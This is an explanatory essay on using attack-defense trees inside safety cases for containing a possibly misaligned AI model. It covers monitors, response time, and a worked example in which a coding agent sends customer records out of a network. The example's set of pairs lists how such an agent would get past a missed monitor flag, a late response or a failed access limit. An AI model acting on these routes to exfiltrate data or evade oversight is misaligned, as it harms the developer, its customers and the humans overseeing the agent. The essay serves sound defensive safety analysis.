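# Attack-Defense Trees in Safety Arguments for Containing a Possibly Misaligned AI Model

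## What attack-defense trees and safety cases are

An attack-defense tree is a diagram of how an attacker could bring about some outcome and how a defender could prevent it. The tree starts with the outcome at the top and branches down into the steps that would lead to it, the measures that would stop each step, the ways around those measures, and so on, until the steps are simple enough to assess directly. Security engineers use these trees to work out which attacks on a system remain feasible, how much the cheapest would cost, or how likely one is to succeed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software have to write safety cases, and developers of AI models have also taken an interest in them since about 2024.

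Attack-defense trees and safety cases both bear on whether the safeguards around a very capable AI model would still prevent serious harm if the model were working against its developer. Anyone who says they would is making a claim about an attacker, a defender and the moves open to each, which are what attack-defense trees describe.

### Safety cases

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case supported by a body of evidence. Each case applies to a specific use of a system in a specific environment, so a new use needs its own case. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that could be false, such as that an aircraft is safe to fly in stated conditions. Evidence is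 any record that bears on the claim, such as test measurements of what a bird strike does to a propeller. The argument explains why the evidence as a whole is enough to support the claim.

Broad claims are hard to test directly, so developers break them into smaller claims until they reach ones they can test, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes. Many authors draw the result as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

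The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries followed. Safety cases appeal to regulators partly because the developer bears the burden of proof and has to show that the risk stays under the regulator's maximum. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends the format to policymakers partly for this reason.

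AI developers had a more specific reason to use safety cases. In 2024 they could mostly argue that a model was safe by showing that it failed at the tasks a catastrophe would require. AISI wrote that year that such tests were enough for existing models, but that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then included some form of safety case in their plans for highly capable models. AISI thought that nobody could yet write a full case for systems much more advanced than those of the day, so it set out to collect sketches instead. Several have appeared since, although Feakins and colleagues complain that this work adopts the term "safety case" more than the engineering practice behind it.

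### What a containment argument assumes

Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer needs a safety argument that doesn't depend on the model being incapable of it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes three. The developer can argue that the model would not cause a catastrophe because it reliably behaves as intended. It can rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned credibility as advisers. Or it can argue that safeguards would stop serious harm even if the model tried to cause it, which is a containment argument (the paper calls it a "control argument"). The threshold for "safe enough" can be a number, and the paper's example is a 0.1% probability of catastrophe over the period the developer runs the system.

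A model is misaligned if it pursues objectives that its developer did not intend. People who write containment arguments assume only that the model may be misaligned, because ruling this out is difficult. A misaligned model might behave well under test while waiting for a better opportunity, so good behavior is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks. Clymer and colleagues describe a version that starts from the assumption that some of the models and users pursue the best strategy available to them for causing a catastrophe. A red team, a group that thinks and acts like the adversary, lists those strategies and tries to show that none succeeds against the safeguards in place.

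This means the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the model's intentions, but the argument depends heavily on the list of strategies. The red team has to be roughly as good at finding strategies as the model is, and Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team probably won't think of everything.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends treating the model much like an untrusted insider, an employee who has legitimate access but whom the company cannot vouch for. Many of the safeguards are already familiar from corporate security, such as access controls, logs, audits and closed environments for running programs. The paper adds monitors, which are people or programs that examine a model's actions and flag suspicious ones. DeepMind envisions a monitor that uses little compute, reads everything and passes doubtful cases to a more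 capable monitor that uses more. Flagging an action does not stop it, so a containment argument also has to cover how someone responds to the flag in time to prevent harm.

The comparison with an insider also applies to the safety case. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a model working inside an organization could in principle influence how people judge its safety. The paper recommends that a safety case address how far to trust its own documents whenever the model can help produce them. Older safety engineering did not face this problem because the systems it analyzed, such as the circuits of a missile silo, could not edit their own safety analysis.

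### From fault trees to attack trees

Fault trees were first used on circuits like these in the early 1960s, when the US Air Force needed to know how likely a Minuteman nuclear missile was to launch by accident. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, credits the method to a Bell Telephone Laboratories report of September 15, 1962. Ericson (1999), an overview of the method, names H. Watson and A. Mearns as its developers and dates its start to around 1961.

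A fault tree places an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. In Boeing's sample tree, an inadvertent launch has three possible causes: a fault could wrongly start the launch sequence, random failures could produce the events of a launch without any sequence, or the sequence could start partway through after failures had already produced the effects of the skipped steps. The engineers split each cause again until they reached failures whose probability they could readily substantiate. They wrote an equation using "and" and "or" for each branch, then used these equations to calculate the top event's probability. Boeing later used the technique in designing aircraft.

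The plan was still far from security work, because one of its ground rules was to assume that failures occur at random. Attackers choose which weakness to exploit, and when an attack needs two failures at once, they arrange both.

In 1991 Weiss adapted the method to deliberate attacks and called the result threat logic trees. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), reproduces his example, in which the attacker wants administrator's rights on a Unix computer. According to the survey, the name "attack tree" comes from a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, but most people know the idea from *Attack Trees*, an article for programmers by Schneier (1999).

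Schneier's main example is a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. Any one of these is enough. Other goals have several parts that are all required. To overhear the combination, for example, the attacker has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it. Schneier assigns a cost to each step at the bottom of the tree and works upward. A goal with alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one, and a goal that needs all its parts costs their sum. On his invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe somebody who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe this way rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to another method, presumably hiring thugs.

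The tree shows the pay raise only as a changed number at the end of one branch, and the analyst has to remember why the number changed.

Schneier's article also didn't define exactly what a tree means. In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk defined a tree's meaning as the set of attacks it allows, where each attack is a collection of steps. Two trees with different shapes are therefore equivalent if they allow the same set of attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk also worked out the conditions under which an analyst can correctly calculate the value at the top of a tree from the values at the bottom.

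### Adding the defender

Kordy, Mauw, Radomirović and Schweitzer presented *Foundations of Attack–Defense Trees* at a workshop in Pisa in September 2010. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2012) published the journal version, *Attack–Defense Trees*. They argued that security is an arms race and that an attack tree shows only one side of it. In one of their examples, people chose dictionary words as passwords, attackers ran through the dictionary, and administrators began to require strong passwords. Users then wrote these on sticky notes or reused them elsewhere, which gave attackers new openings. To record such a history, the diagram has to let a defense counter an attack and a further attack counter that defense, to any depth.

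A stockroom with a guarded door is enough to show how this works:

```
Enter the stockroom               attacker's goal
├── Steal the key                 attacker
└── Force the lock                attacker
    └── Post a guard              defender, against forcing the lock
        └── Bribe the guard       attacker, against the guard
```

The attacker can get into the stockroom by either stealing the key or forcing the lock. A guard at the door stops anyone from forcing the lock, unless the attacker bribes the guard.

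The outcome at the top is the root event. Splitting it into two ways of getting in is called a refinement. This one is an OR refinement because either way is enough. An AND refinement requires all of its parts, as when an attacker can overpower the guard only with both greater numbers and weapons. The guard is a countermeasure to forcing the lock, and the bribe is a countermeasure to the guard. Steps that are not split further are called basic actions.

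In this tree, the guard counters only the forcing of the lock, so even if he is incorruptible, the attacker can still steal the key and walk in. If the guard checks everybody, key or no key, he belongs one level up, as a countermeasure to entering the stockroom. To place him in the tree, the owner has to work out what the guard actually does at the door. In their own, larger example, Kordy and colleagues note that a guard usually carries keys to the whole building, so hiring one creates another set of keys to steal.

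### Where the two meet

Safety cases and attack-defense trees both break a statement that is too large to check into parts that are small enough to check. A safety case breaks a claim into the reasons for believing it, while an attack-defense tree breaks a root event into the ways it could happen. If the claim is that the root event will not happen, one can be translated into the other. The defender must then show that every alternative open to the attacker fails, but for an attack that needs several steps together, it is enough to show that one step fails.

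Some AI safety cases already reason in this way without drawing the tree. Google DeepMind argues in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. This is an AND refinement with a blocked step, although the argument concerns the model's inability rather than its containment. Six outside reviewers examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They looked for routes to severe harm that need no stealth and found historical examples. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The reviewers also found that the premise that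 humans under ordinary oversight cannot do severe harm rested on an analogy, without formal threat modeling. The case had left out severe harm without stealth, which in a tree would be an alternative directly under the root. Drawing the tree would have let a critic see the list of alternatives, but it would not have supplied the missing one.

So the tree could be at most one component of a safety case. The case would also need separate arguments and evidence that the tree's branches cover the real possibilities and that the values at the bottom are sound.

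As of December 2026, no published safety case for an AI model appears to use a formal attack-defense tree. The published sketches use notations from the safety-case tradition. Clymer and colleagues draw theirs in GSN, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses a CAE diagram. The DeepMind reviewers brainstormed their list of risk pathways as a group, then worked out four of them in more detail.

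Researchers who have applied a systematic hazard-finding method to containment have used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) rather than attack-defense trees. In STPA, analysts map who controls what in a system and examine how each control action could lead to harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to a published sketch of a containment safety case. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to an AI coding agent inside a company. One hazard it identifies is that oversight staff order a shutdown only after the agent has produced harmful output. No component has failed in that scenario, but the command arrives too late. The stockroom tree could not represent this hazard because it records whether there is a guard but not how fast he moves.

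The closest work on attack-defense trees is *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026). It builds trees for a healthcare assistant that runs on a large language model, one for each of three outcomes: interference in medical procedures, a leak of patient records, and loss of access to the service. It scores each attack path with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard that security teams use to rate software flaws, and compares packages of defenses by how much they reduce those scores relative to their cost. Many of the paths run through a few shared points, where a single defense helps against several attacks.

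But Nagaraja and Bahsi wrote a security assessment rather than a safety case, and the attackers in it are people who exploit the language model as part of the system. A tree for a containment argument would treat the model as an attacker, and its author would have much less evidence for assigning values. Nagaraja and Bahsi could take many of their scores from records of known software vulnerabilities, but no such records existed for attacks specific to language models, so they used stated assumptions for those. For steps taken by a misaligned model, an author would probably have to base almost all the values on assumptions and purpose-built tests.

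## Stating the claim that the tree must support

"The model is contained" is too vague to put at the top of a tree. Two people who agree on every fact about a deployment could still disagree about whether the model was contained, if one counts any leaked file as a failure and the other counts only disasters. Before drawing the tree, the author has to specify which outcome is unacceptable, in which deployment, over which period, and how likely it is allowed to be.

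### From "contained" to a root event

DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the trouble with leaving these open. It claims that the model cannot cause "severe harm" by scheming, which means covertly pursuing objectives its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers supplied a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "the AI model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also wanted to know how long the case would stay valid, since developers keep improving some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack.

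*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a later paper by the review's lead author and others, gives a more exact claim. Its fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the code. The claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. "The agent" means a particular model version with particular supporting software and permissions. If RobotCorp changes any of these, the agent may only propose code, not merge it, until the company validates it again.

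The agent works for three months, but a robot running its code could injure someone years later. RobotCorp therefore counts harm over the lifetime of the products. A root event may need two time limits, one for the model's actions and one for the resulting harm.

The draft then divides the 1 in 10,000 among types of harm. Half goes to harm involving human malice, and the other half is split equally between mistakes and scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. These shares add up correctly only if every scenario falls under exactly one heading, and the draft's rule for scenarios with mixed causes has not yet been tested. Further down, the draft allows harm through product code the full 1 in 40,000. That leaves nothing for harm the agent does directly to RobotCorp's own systems, though according to the draft, the shares at that level have not yet been set.

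The root event can be one that comes before the final harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest replacing the claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" with claims that rule out concrete outcomes, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the server. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) includes an AI system running code without monitoring among its examples of unacceptable outcomes. Developers can test for such events far more easily than for a catastrophe. But a tree with an earlier event at its root covers only the harms that come about through that event, so the safety case needs another argument for the rest.

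The acceptable probability also needs a justification. Clymer and colleagues want lower limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses one argument, based on policy or regulation, to justify the threshold and another to show that the system meets it. The RobotCorp safety case does not derive its 1 in 10,000 threshold and lists this as an open problem.

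Some safety cases limit expected harm instead, such as expected deaths per year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* does this with an unspecified threshold, T. It also accounts for the time corrections take. If the developer needs a month to bring rising risk back down, the forecast for the coming month has to stay below T. An attack-defense tree suits a limit on probability better, because its root event either happens or doesn't.

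### Harm, and harm if the model tries

"Harm is unlikely" and "harm is unlikely if the model tries to cause it" are different claims. They are related by a simple formula:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(harm given attempt)

This holds when the harm can only come from an attempt. If accidents also count, the author has to add the probability of harm without an attempt, or address accidents in a separate case, as RobotCorp does.

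Suppose safeguards would fail to stop 5% of attempts. To meet the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example, the developer would also have to show that the probability of an attempt is at most 2%. To meet RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 40,000, that probability would have to be at most 1 in 2,000. I don't think anyone knows how to establish figures like these for a capable model that might behave well only while people are watching.

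A containment argument usually avoids estimating P(attempt) by setting it to 1. P(harm) then equals P(harm given attempt), and if the model is less likely to try, the true risk is lower than calculated. Balesni and colleagues split P(harm) further, into the probabilities that the model can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that harm follows if it does. They consider the science behind the second too immature for a core argument, although they would accept evidence of alignment as support.

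The conditional claim is also more practical to test. A red team can play the part of a hostile model and make as many attempts as the developer wants to study, though it cannot determine how often a real model would try.

Setting P(attempt) to 1 means that the safety argument must rely entirely on safeguards. RobotCorp compares its own case with British government guidance on human insiders, which treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary for a malicious act. Because P(attempt) = 1 assumes the motivation, a developer gets no credit for successfully training a model to be well-behaved.

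The claim must also specify which adversary is making the attempt. In RobotCorp's safety argument, the assumed adversary writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and has read the whole codebase and the review process, but cannot alter the environment in which the checks run. A capable model would choose its approach, so the limit must hold for the best attempt available to such an adversary. The average success rate across good and bad attempts could be low even if one of them nearly always worked.

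A conditional claim also depends on where the model runs. The RobotCorp paper argues that DeepMind's case was presented as an argument from inability but was in effect a containment argument, because it relied on oversight inside the company. If RobotCorp bought the model, it would not get that oversight.

### The claim for the running example

From here on, the example is an invented AI developer that runs one of its models as a coding agent on an internal network. The network also holds customer records. The root event is that the agent deliberately gets at least 1,000 of these records to a machine outside the network. The claim about it is:

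If the agent tries to send customer records out of the network during its 90-day deployment, there is at most a 5% chance that 1,000 or more get out before anything stops it.

| Part of the claim | RobotCorp | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Over $10 million lost, any death, or more than one casualty | At least 1,000 customer records leave the network |
| Deployment | One coding agent with stated software and permissions | One coding agent with stated software, permissions and safeguards |
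| Period | Three months of work, with harm counted over the products' lifetime | 90 days |
| Condition | None at the top, but the scheming branch assumes misalignment | The agent makes an attempt |
| Limit | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

I chose 5% to keep the arithmetic easy, but it would be far too high a limit for a catastrophe. The limit applies to a single attempt, so the argument needs a further calculation if the model can try again. A leak of 900 records would not count as the root event, so a developer who cares about smaller leaks would need another claim.

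### Where the tree sits in the safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation with a hypothetical claim that a developer can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The paper splits the claim into three activities that together take up to seven days. This total is right only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the paper states that assumption as a side-claim, which a reviewer can challenge. The lowest level contains evidence, such as a successful test of the emergency procedure, and another side-claim that the test was realistic.

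In the running example, the tree would fit into the case roughly like this:

```
Claim: given an attempt, the chance of the root event is at most 5%
└── Argument: calculate the chance with an attack-defense tree
    ├── Side-claim: the tree describes this deployment and outcome
    ├── Claim: the tree includes every route that matters
    ├── Claim: the values at the leaves are sound
    └── Claim: with these values, the root comes to 5% or less
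        └── Evidence: the tree and its calculation
```

The calculation supports only the claim about the value at the root. If an engineer gives the agent new permissions on day 30, the calculated value stays the same even though the tree no longer describes the deployment. The tree also can't justify its scope, such as the decision to leave out people who misuse the agent. A leaf value of 2% could come from 500 realistic trials or from a guess, and the calculation treats both the same way, so the safety case needs to present the evidence for leaf values separately.

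The 5% limit is also separate from confidence in the argument, though the two are easy to confuse. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecast, where a forecaster can predict sun and separately be 95% confident in the prediction. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that the 5% limit is correct and has no idea what the risk is if it is wrong. The reviewer can then conclude only that the chance of harm is at most 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%. Doubt about the argument accounts for 20 of those 24 percentage points, and stronger safeguards would reduce those 20 points only if they also made the argument more convincing.

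High confidence is hard to reach even in a small argument. Barrett and colleagues examined an argument fragment with seven components and found that, if all seven are necessary and independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each. They warn against taking such figures literally. In an interview study they cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

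### Countermeasures and defeaters

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. A defeater weakens an argument about the system, whereas a countermeasure defeats an attack on the system. The two are easy to confuse because both can appear in a diagram as a box attached to the thing they oppose.

Suppose that the developer in the running example installs a filter on outgoing traffic, and that the filter blocks every transfer in a week of tests. The filter is a countermeasure. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater, which here might look like this:

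- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log showing that records got past the filter last month.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Perhaps half of the test results are missing.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. Perhaps the tests were accurate but used only small files.

The developer might deal with the last of these by running more tests, without changing the filter. If the new tests show that large files get through, the developer has found a weakness in the system, and that belongs in the tree.

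The distinction between rebutting and undercutting comes from informal logic, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) already used it in safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method behind the RobotCorp case, makes a documented search for defeaters part of the case. One way to search is to write a counter-case arguing that the top claim is false. This is meant to offset people's tendency to look for support for a case they are building.

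RobotCorp lists 18 defeaters. One that it rates as high in severity is that the agent may act faster than the people overseeing it can respond. Another is that RobotCorp's argument for code oversight requires four properties of the safeguards to have no failure in common, which nobody has shown. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasoning, assumptions and severity for each defeater, including dismissed ones, so that a reviewer can check why they were dismissed.

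The result of a tree can create or remove a defeater. In *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) derive an attack tree from the safety argument for a car's airbag, let security engineers add countermeasures, and feed the result back into the argument. They express confidence in the argument as levels of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that sum to 1, which start at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in their example. If nobody has assessed security, uncertainty rises to 0.7. If an assessment shows that the risk is acceptable, belief rises to 0.9, and if it shows that the risk is unacceptable, disbelief rises to about 0.7.

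I would not read much into the exact figures, since they depend on a weight that the analyst picks and an update rule presented only as a simple example. The arrangement is more useful than the figures. The tree and the safety argument remain separate documents, and a finding in one has a stated effect on the other.

### Treating the tree as an argument

A more ambitious approach treats the tree and the safety argument as the same kind of object. The position paper *Attack-Defence Frameworks* (Gabbay, Horne and colleagues, 2020) connects attack-defense trees with formal argumentation, which studies how to decide which arguments to accept when some attack others.

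The basic procedure is to accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject whatever the accepted arguments attack, remove all of these, and repeat. In the stockroom example, nothing attacks the bribe, so it is accepted. The bribe attacks the guard, so the guard is rejected. Nothing else attacks forcing the lock, so that is accepted too. One would read the tree the same way.

Plain argumentation treats each argument as a single unit, but an attacker may have several ways to reach a goal, each with several parts. Gabbay and colleagues therefore let every argument be an attack tree. To defeat the argument, an opponent must block every way of reaching the goal. If all the parts of one way are necessary, defeating any one of them blocks it.

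They also add a relation for support. In one example, a company can keep a service running on either of its own two servers or on rented cloud capacity. An attacker disables both servers by flooding them with traffic. The procedure still accepts "the service is available" and identifies the cloud capacity as the reason. A reviewer could use this kind of explanation because it identifies the safeguard that the conclusion depends on. The framework can also represent a defense that makes a new attack possible, and it lets one step appear in several places without being counted more than once.

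Gabbay and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their method. It treats each argument as either accepted or rejected, so bribing a guard has the same effect as overpowering him, even though a bribe may only make him less reliable. It doesn't yet account for budgets or handle arguments that attack each other in a circle. It also gives the same meaning to some trees that should differ. If attackers need both knives and greater numbers to overpower a guard, searching visitors at the door should counter only the knives, but the method can't represent that.

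For a safety case, I think the bigger obstacle is that a goal in the framework fails once an opponent has defeated everything that supports it, whereas a claim can still be true after every argument for it has been refuted, because there may be another argument that nobody has thought of. The paper mentions this difference only briefly. If a reviewer refutes the case that an agent is contained, the agent may still be contained, but the developer no longer has a good reason to say so. A single diagram of attacks and doubts would have to distinguish a failure of containment from a failure of the argument for it, and the framework doesn't do that.

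### Do AI safety cases follow established practice?

Feakins and colleagues (2026) criticize AI safety cases for departing from established engineering practice. Their main concern is that these cases mostly rely on testing a finished model and arguing that it is safe to deploy because nobody found a problem. Aircraft engineers also test, but they rely on design decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues also object to claims that rest on evidence with no argument connecting the two, and to a focus on catastrophes that leaves unclear when a known fault, such as a badly specified goal, starts to count as a hazard.

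Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce the risk from any hazard that remains, and then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A containment argument that sets P(attempt) to 1 starts at the second step, because it assumes the hazard is still present. The number at the root of the tree would therefore stay the same even if better training made the model much less likely to attempt anything.

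The best reply is that a containment argument deliberately leaves out the effects of training. Aircraft engineers can explain how a design decision makes an engine safer, but AI developers can't yet show with similar confidence that a training decision has made a model less likely to turn against them. Including that decision in the calculation could therefore make the case look stronger than it is. Other parts of the safety case can cover training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* takes its central evidence from the training method. Balesni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a full case would have to cover training and testing as well as deployment, because a scheming model could do damage before its release. The RobotCorp case, which Bloomfield co-wrote, applies an established assurance method in detail.

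I find this convincing about P(attempt), but it doesn't answer the rest of the criticism. The RobotCorp case is still a draft, with much of its evidence yet to be gathered, and it argues only that further work is worth funding. It also makes one of the same complaints, expressing surprise that DeepMind's case did not start by listing the ways harm could occur, as safety engineers normally would.

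Meeting a fixed threshold is also not enough under British safety regulation. Its principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" requires developers to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the tree in the running example gave 4%, the developer would have met the 5% limit, but would still have to make a cheap change to the filter if it would bring the figure down to 2%.

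## Drawing the tree and fixing its meaning

Before anyone can calculate a figure such as 4% from an attack-defense tree, its author must settle how the boxes connect and what the connections mean. Otherwise, two engineers looking at the same drawing could disagree about whether one safeguard or two would have to fail before records left the network.

### The grammar

Every tree has two players, called the proponent and the opponent. The root is the proponent's goal. Either the attacker or the defender can be the proponent. In Kordy and colleagues' main example, the root is a hosting company's goal of protecting its customers' data, so the company is the proponent. In a containment argument, the proponent is the model and the opponent is the developer.

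Kordy and Wideł, in *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels*, give the rules for building a tree as a short grammar. With p for the proponent and o for the opponent, it comes to two lines:

```
Tp  ::=  bp  |  ORp(Tp, ..., Tp)  |  ANDp(Tp, ..., Tp)  |  Cp(Tp, To)
To  ::=  bo  |  ORo(To, ..., To)  |  ANDo(To, ..., To)  |  Co(To, Tp)
```

T stands for any tree, b for a basic action, and the vertical bar separates the options. A goal can be a basic action, an OR or AND refinement into goals of the same side, or a goal with a countermeasure attached. C is the counter operator, and C(g, h) means that g becomes impossible if the other side achieves h. The stockroom tree looks like this:

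```
ORp(steal key, Cp(force lock, Co(post guard, bribe guard)))
```

The grammar rules out some mistakes. For example, an author can't list the guard among the ways into the stockroom, because ORp accepts only the attacker's goals.

Kordy and colleagues allow each node only one countermeasure. This doesn't limit what a tree can express, because several countermeasures can go under a shared parent. But whoever draws the tree must then choose OR or AND for that parent, and the choice matters a great deal for monitoring.

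### The example tree

The coding agent in the running example has two routes to the root event. On route 1, it takes a harmful action within its permitted work (a1). An access limit can't prevent this because the agent needs the same access to do its job. The developer can stop it only if a monitor flags the action (m) and a response comes in time (r). On route 2, the agent acts outside its permitted access (a2), such as by opening a database unrelated to its task. An access limit (l) counters this.

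```
At least 1,000 records leave the network          agent, OR
├── Harmful action inside permitted work (a1)     agent
│   └── Stop the action                           developer, against a1, AND
│       ├── A monitor flags it (m)                developer
│       └── A response comes in time (r)          developer
└── Action outside permitted access (a2)          agent
    └── Access limit (l)                          developer, against a2
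```

In the grammar, the whole tree is ORp(Cp(a1, ANDo(m, r)), Cp(a2, l)). The label "Stop the action" does not appear because a refined node means only what its children and its operator mean. If stopping the action required anything besides m and r, that requirement would need its own box.

Some related diagrams, such as the attack countermeasure tree mentioned in Kordy and colleagues' survey, have separate kinds of node for detecting an attack and for mitigating it. An attack-defense tree uses the same kind of node for both, so in this drawing only the AND shows that a flag is useless without a response, and it doesn't show that the flag has to come first. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) adds an ordered AND to attack trees for cases like this.

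The leaves also need careful wording. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) describes both sides as choosing which of their basic steps to activate. This suits the stockroom, whose owner chooses whether to post a guard. A developer can choose to run a monitor, but can't choose whether it flags a particular action. According to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), attack-defense trees have "semantic overload", particularly in their defense nodes. A box labeled "monitor" could stand for a program, the decision to run it, or the flag it raises. Here m means that a monitor flags this action. If m meant only that the developer runs a monitor, the tree would imply that a running monitor flags everything.

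### From the tree to a formula

The most common way to give a tree a meaning is the propositional semantics, which turns it into a formula of logic. Each basic action becomes a variable that is true if the action happens. OR becomes ∨ ("or"), AND becomes ∧ ("and"), and C(g, h) becomes g ∧ ¬h ("g and not h"). For the example tree, working upward from the leaves:

| Part of the tree | Formula |
|---|---|
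| ANDo(m, r) | m ∧ r |
| Cp(a1, ANDo(m, r)) | a1 ∧ ¬(m ∧ r) |
| Cp(a2, l) | a2 ∧ ¬l |
| The whole tree | (a1 ∧ ¬(m ∧ r)) ∨ (a2 ∧ ¬l) |

Suppose the agent tries both routes, so a1 and a2 are both true. The variables m, r and l can then take eight combinations of values, and the developer prevents the root event only when all three are true.

Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer proved in *Computational Aspects of Attack–Defense Trees* that every such formula is true for some combination of values, because the proponent can always do everything while the opponent does nothing. Every tree therefore allows an attack, so a reviewer should ask whether the root event is still possible when particular defenses work. In the example, it is impossible if m, r and l are all true, because the formula is then false whatever the agent does. The developer still has to show that all three would be true.

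They also proved that an extra action by one side can never hurt that side. This holds for a single action, and OR and AND preserve it. The "not" in a countermeasure reverses an action's effect exactly where the tree switches sides, so the action still can't hurt the side that takes it. The proof requires that the two sides share no basic actions.

This means the tree can't represent a defense that also helps the attacker. Suppose the developer's monitoring system stores copies of everything it reads, including customer records. Installing it gives the agent another place to find those records. The tree's author could add the copies as a third route, but that route would remain in the tree even if the developer removed the monitoring system. Drawing a separate tree for each arrangement of safeguards would be safer. The argumentation framework of Gabbay and colleagues can represent a defense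 that opens a new attack, so the limitation isn't inherent in diagrams of this sort.

Another of their results raises the question of what defense nodes are for. If m′, r′ and l′ mean that the monitor misses the action, the response comes too late and the access limit fails, the example becomes:

(a1 ∧ (m′ ∨ r′)) ∨ (a2 ∧ l′)

This is an ordinary attack tree with no countermeasures, and it is much like a fault tree. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer welcome the conversion because any algorithm for attack trees then works on attack-defense trees with no extra computation. It also means that defense nodes add nothing to the logic under this semantics. They are still useful because they record why a value changed, which Schneier's tree for the safe didn't do.

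### From the tree to a list of pairs

A formula answers yes or no, but a reviewer usually wants to know how the root event could come about. For this purpose Bossuat and Kordy (2017), in *Evil Twins*, introduced the set semantics. It turns a tree into a list of pairs (P, O). Each pair means that the proponent succeeds by taking every action in P, provided the opponent takes none of the actions in O. The example tree has three pairs:

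({a1}, {m}), ({a1}, {r}), ({a2}, {l})

Their derivation starts from the leaves again. The agent's action a1 gives ({a1}, ∅), where ∅ is the empty set, and the developer's action m gives (∅, {m}). An ORp node joins its children's lists into one. An ANDp or Cp node merges every pair from one child with every pair from the other.

For the developer's goals, OR and AND swap roles, because the list still records how the agent can succeed. If a defense needs two parts, it fails if either is absent, so ANDo(m, r) gives two pairs, (∅, {m}) and (∅, {r}). Merging each with ({a1}, ∅) gives the two pairs for route 1. Route 2 gives ({a2}, {l}), and the OR at the root joins the lists. A Co node, where the agent counters a defense, also joins the lists, because the agent can succeed if the defense is absent or by overcoming it.

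Each pair points the reviewer to different evidence:

- **({a1}, {m})** means that a missed flag is enough. It makes no difference how quickly the developer's staff can respond, because nobody alerts them. The reviewer needs to see how reliably the monitor flags harmful actions that use permitted access.
- **({a1}, {r})** means that a late response is enough, even if the monitor flags everything. Better detection would not help here. The reviewer needs measurements of the time from a flag to the moment the action actually stops, compared with the time the transfer takes.
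- **({a2}, {l})** means that the access limit is the only obstacle on route 2. The reviewer needs evidence that the permissions actually in force match the written ones on all 90 days.

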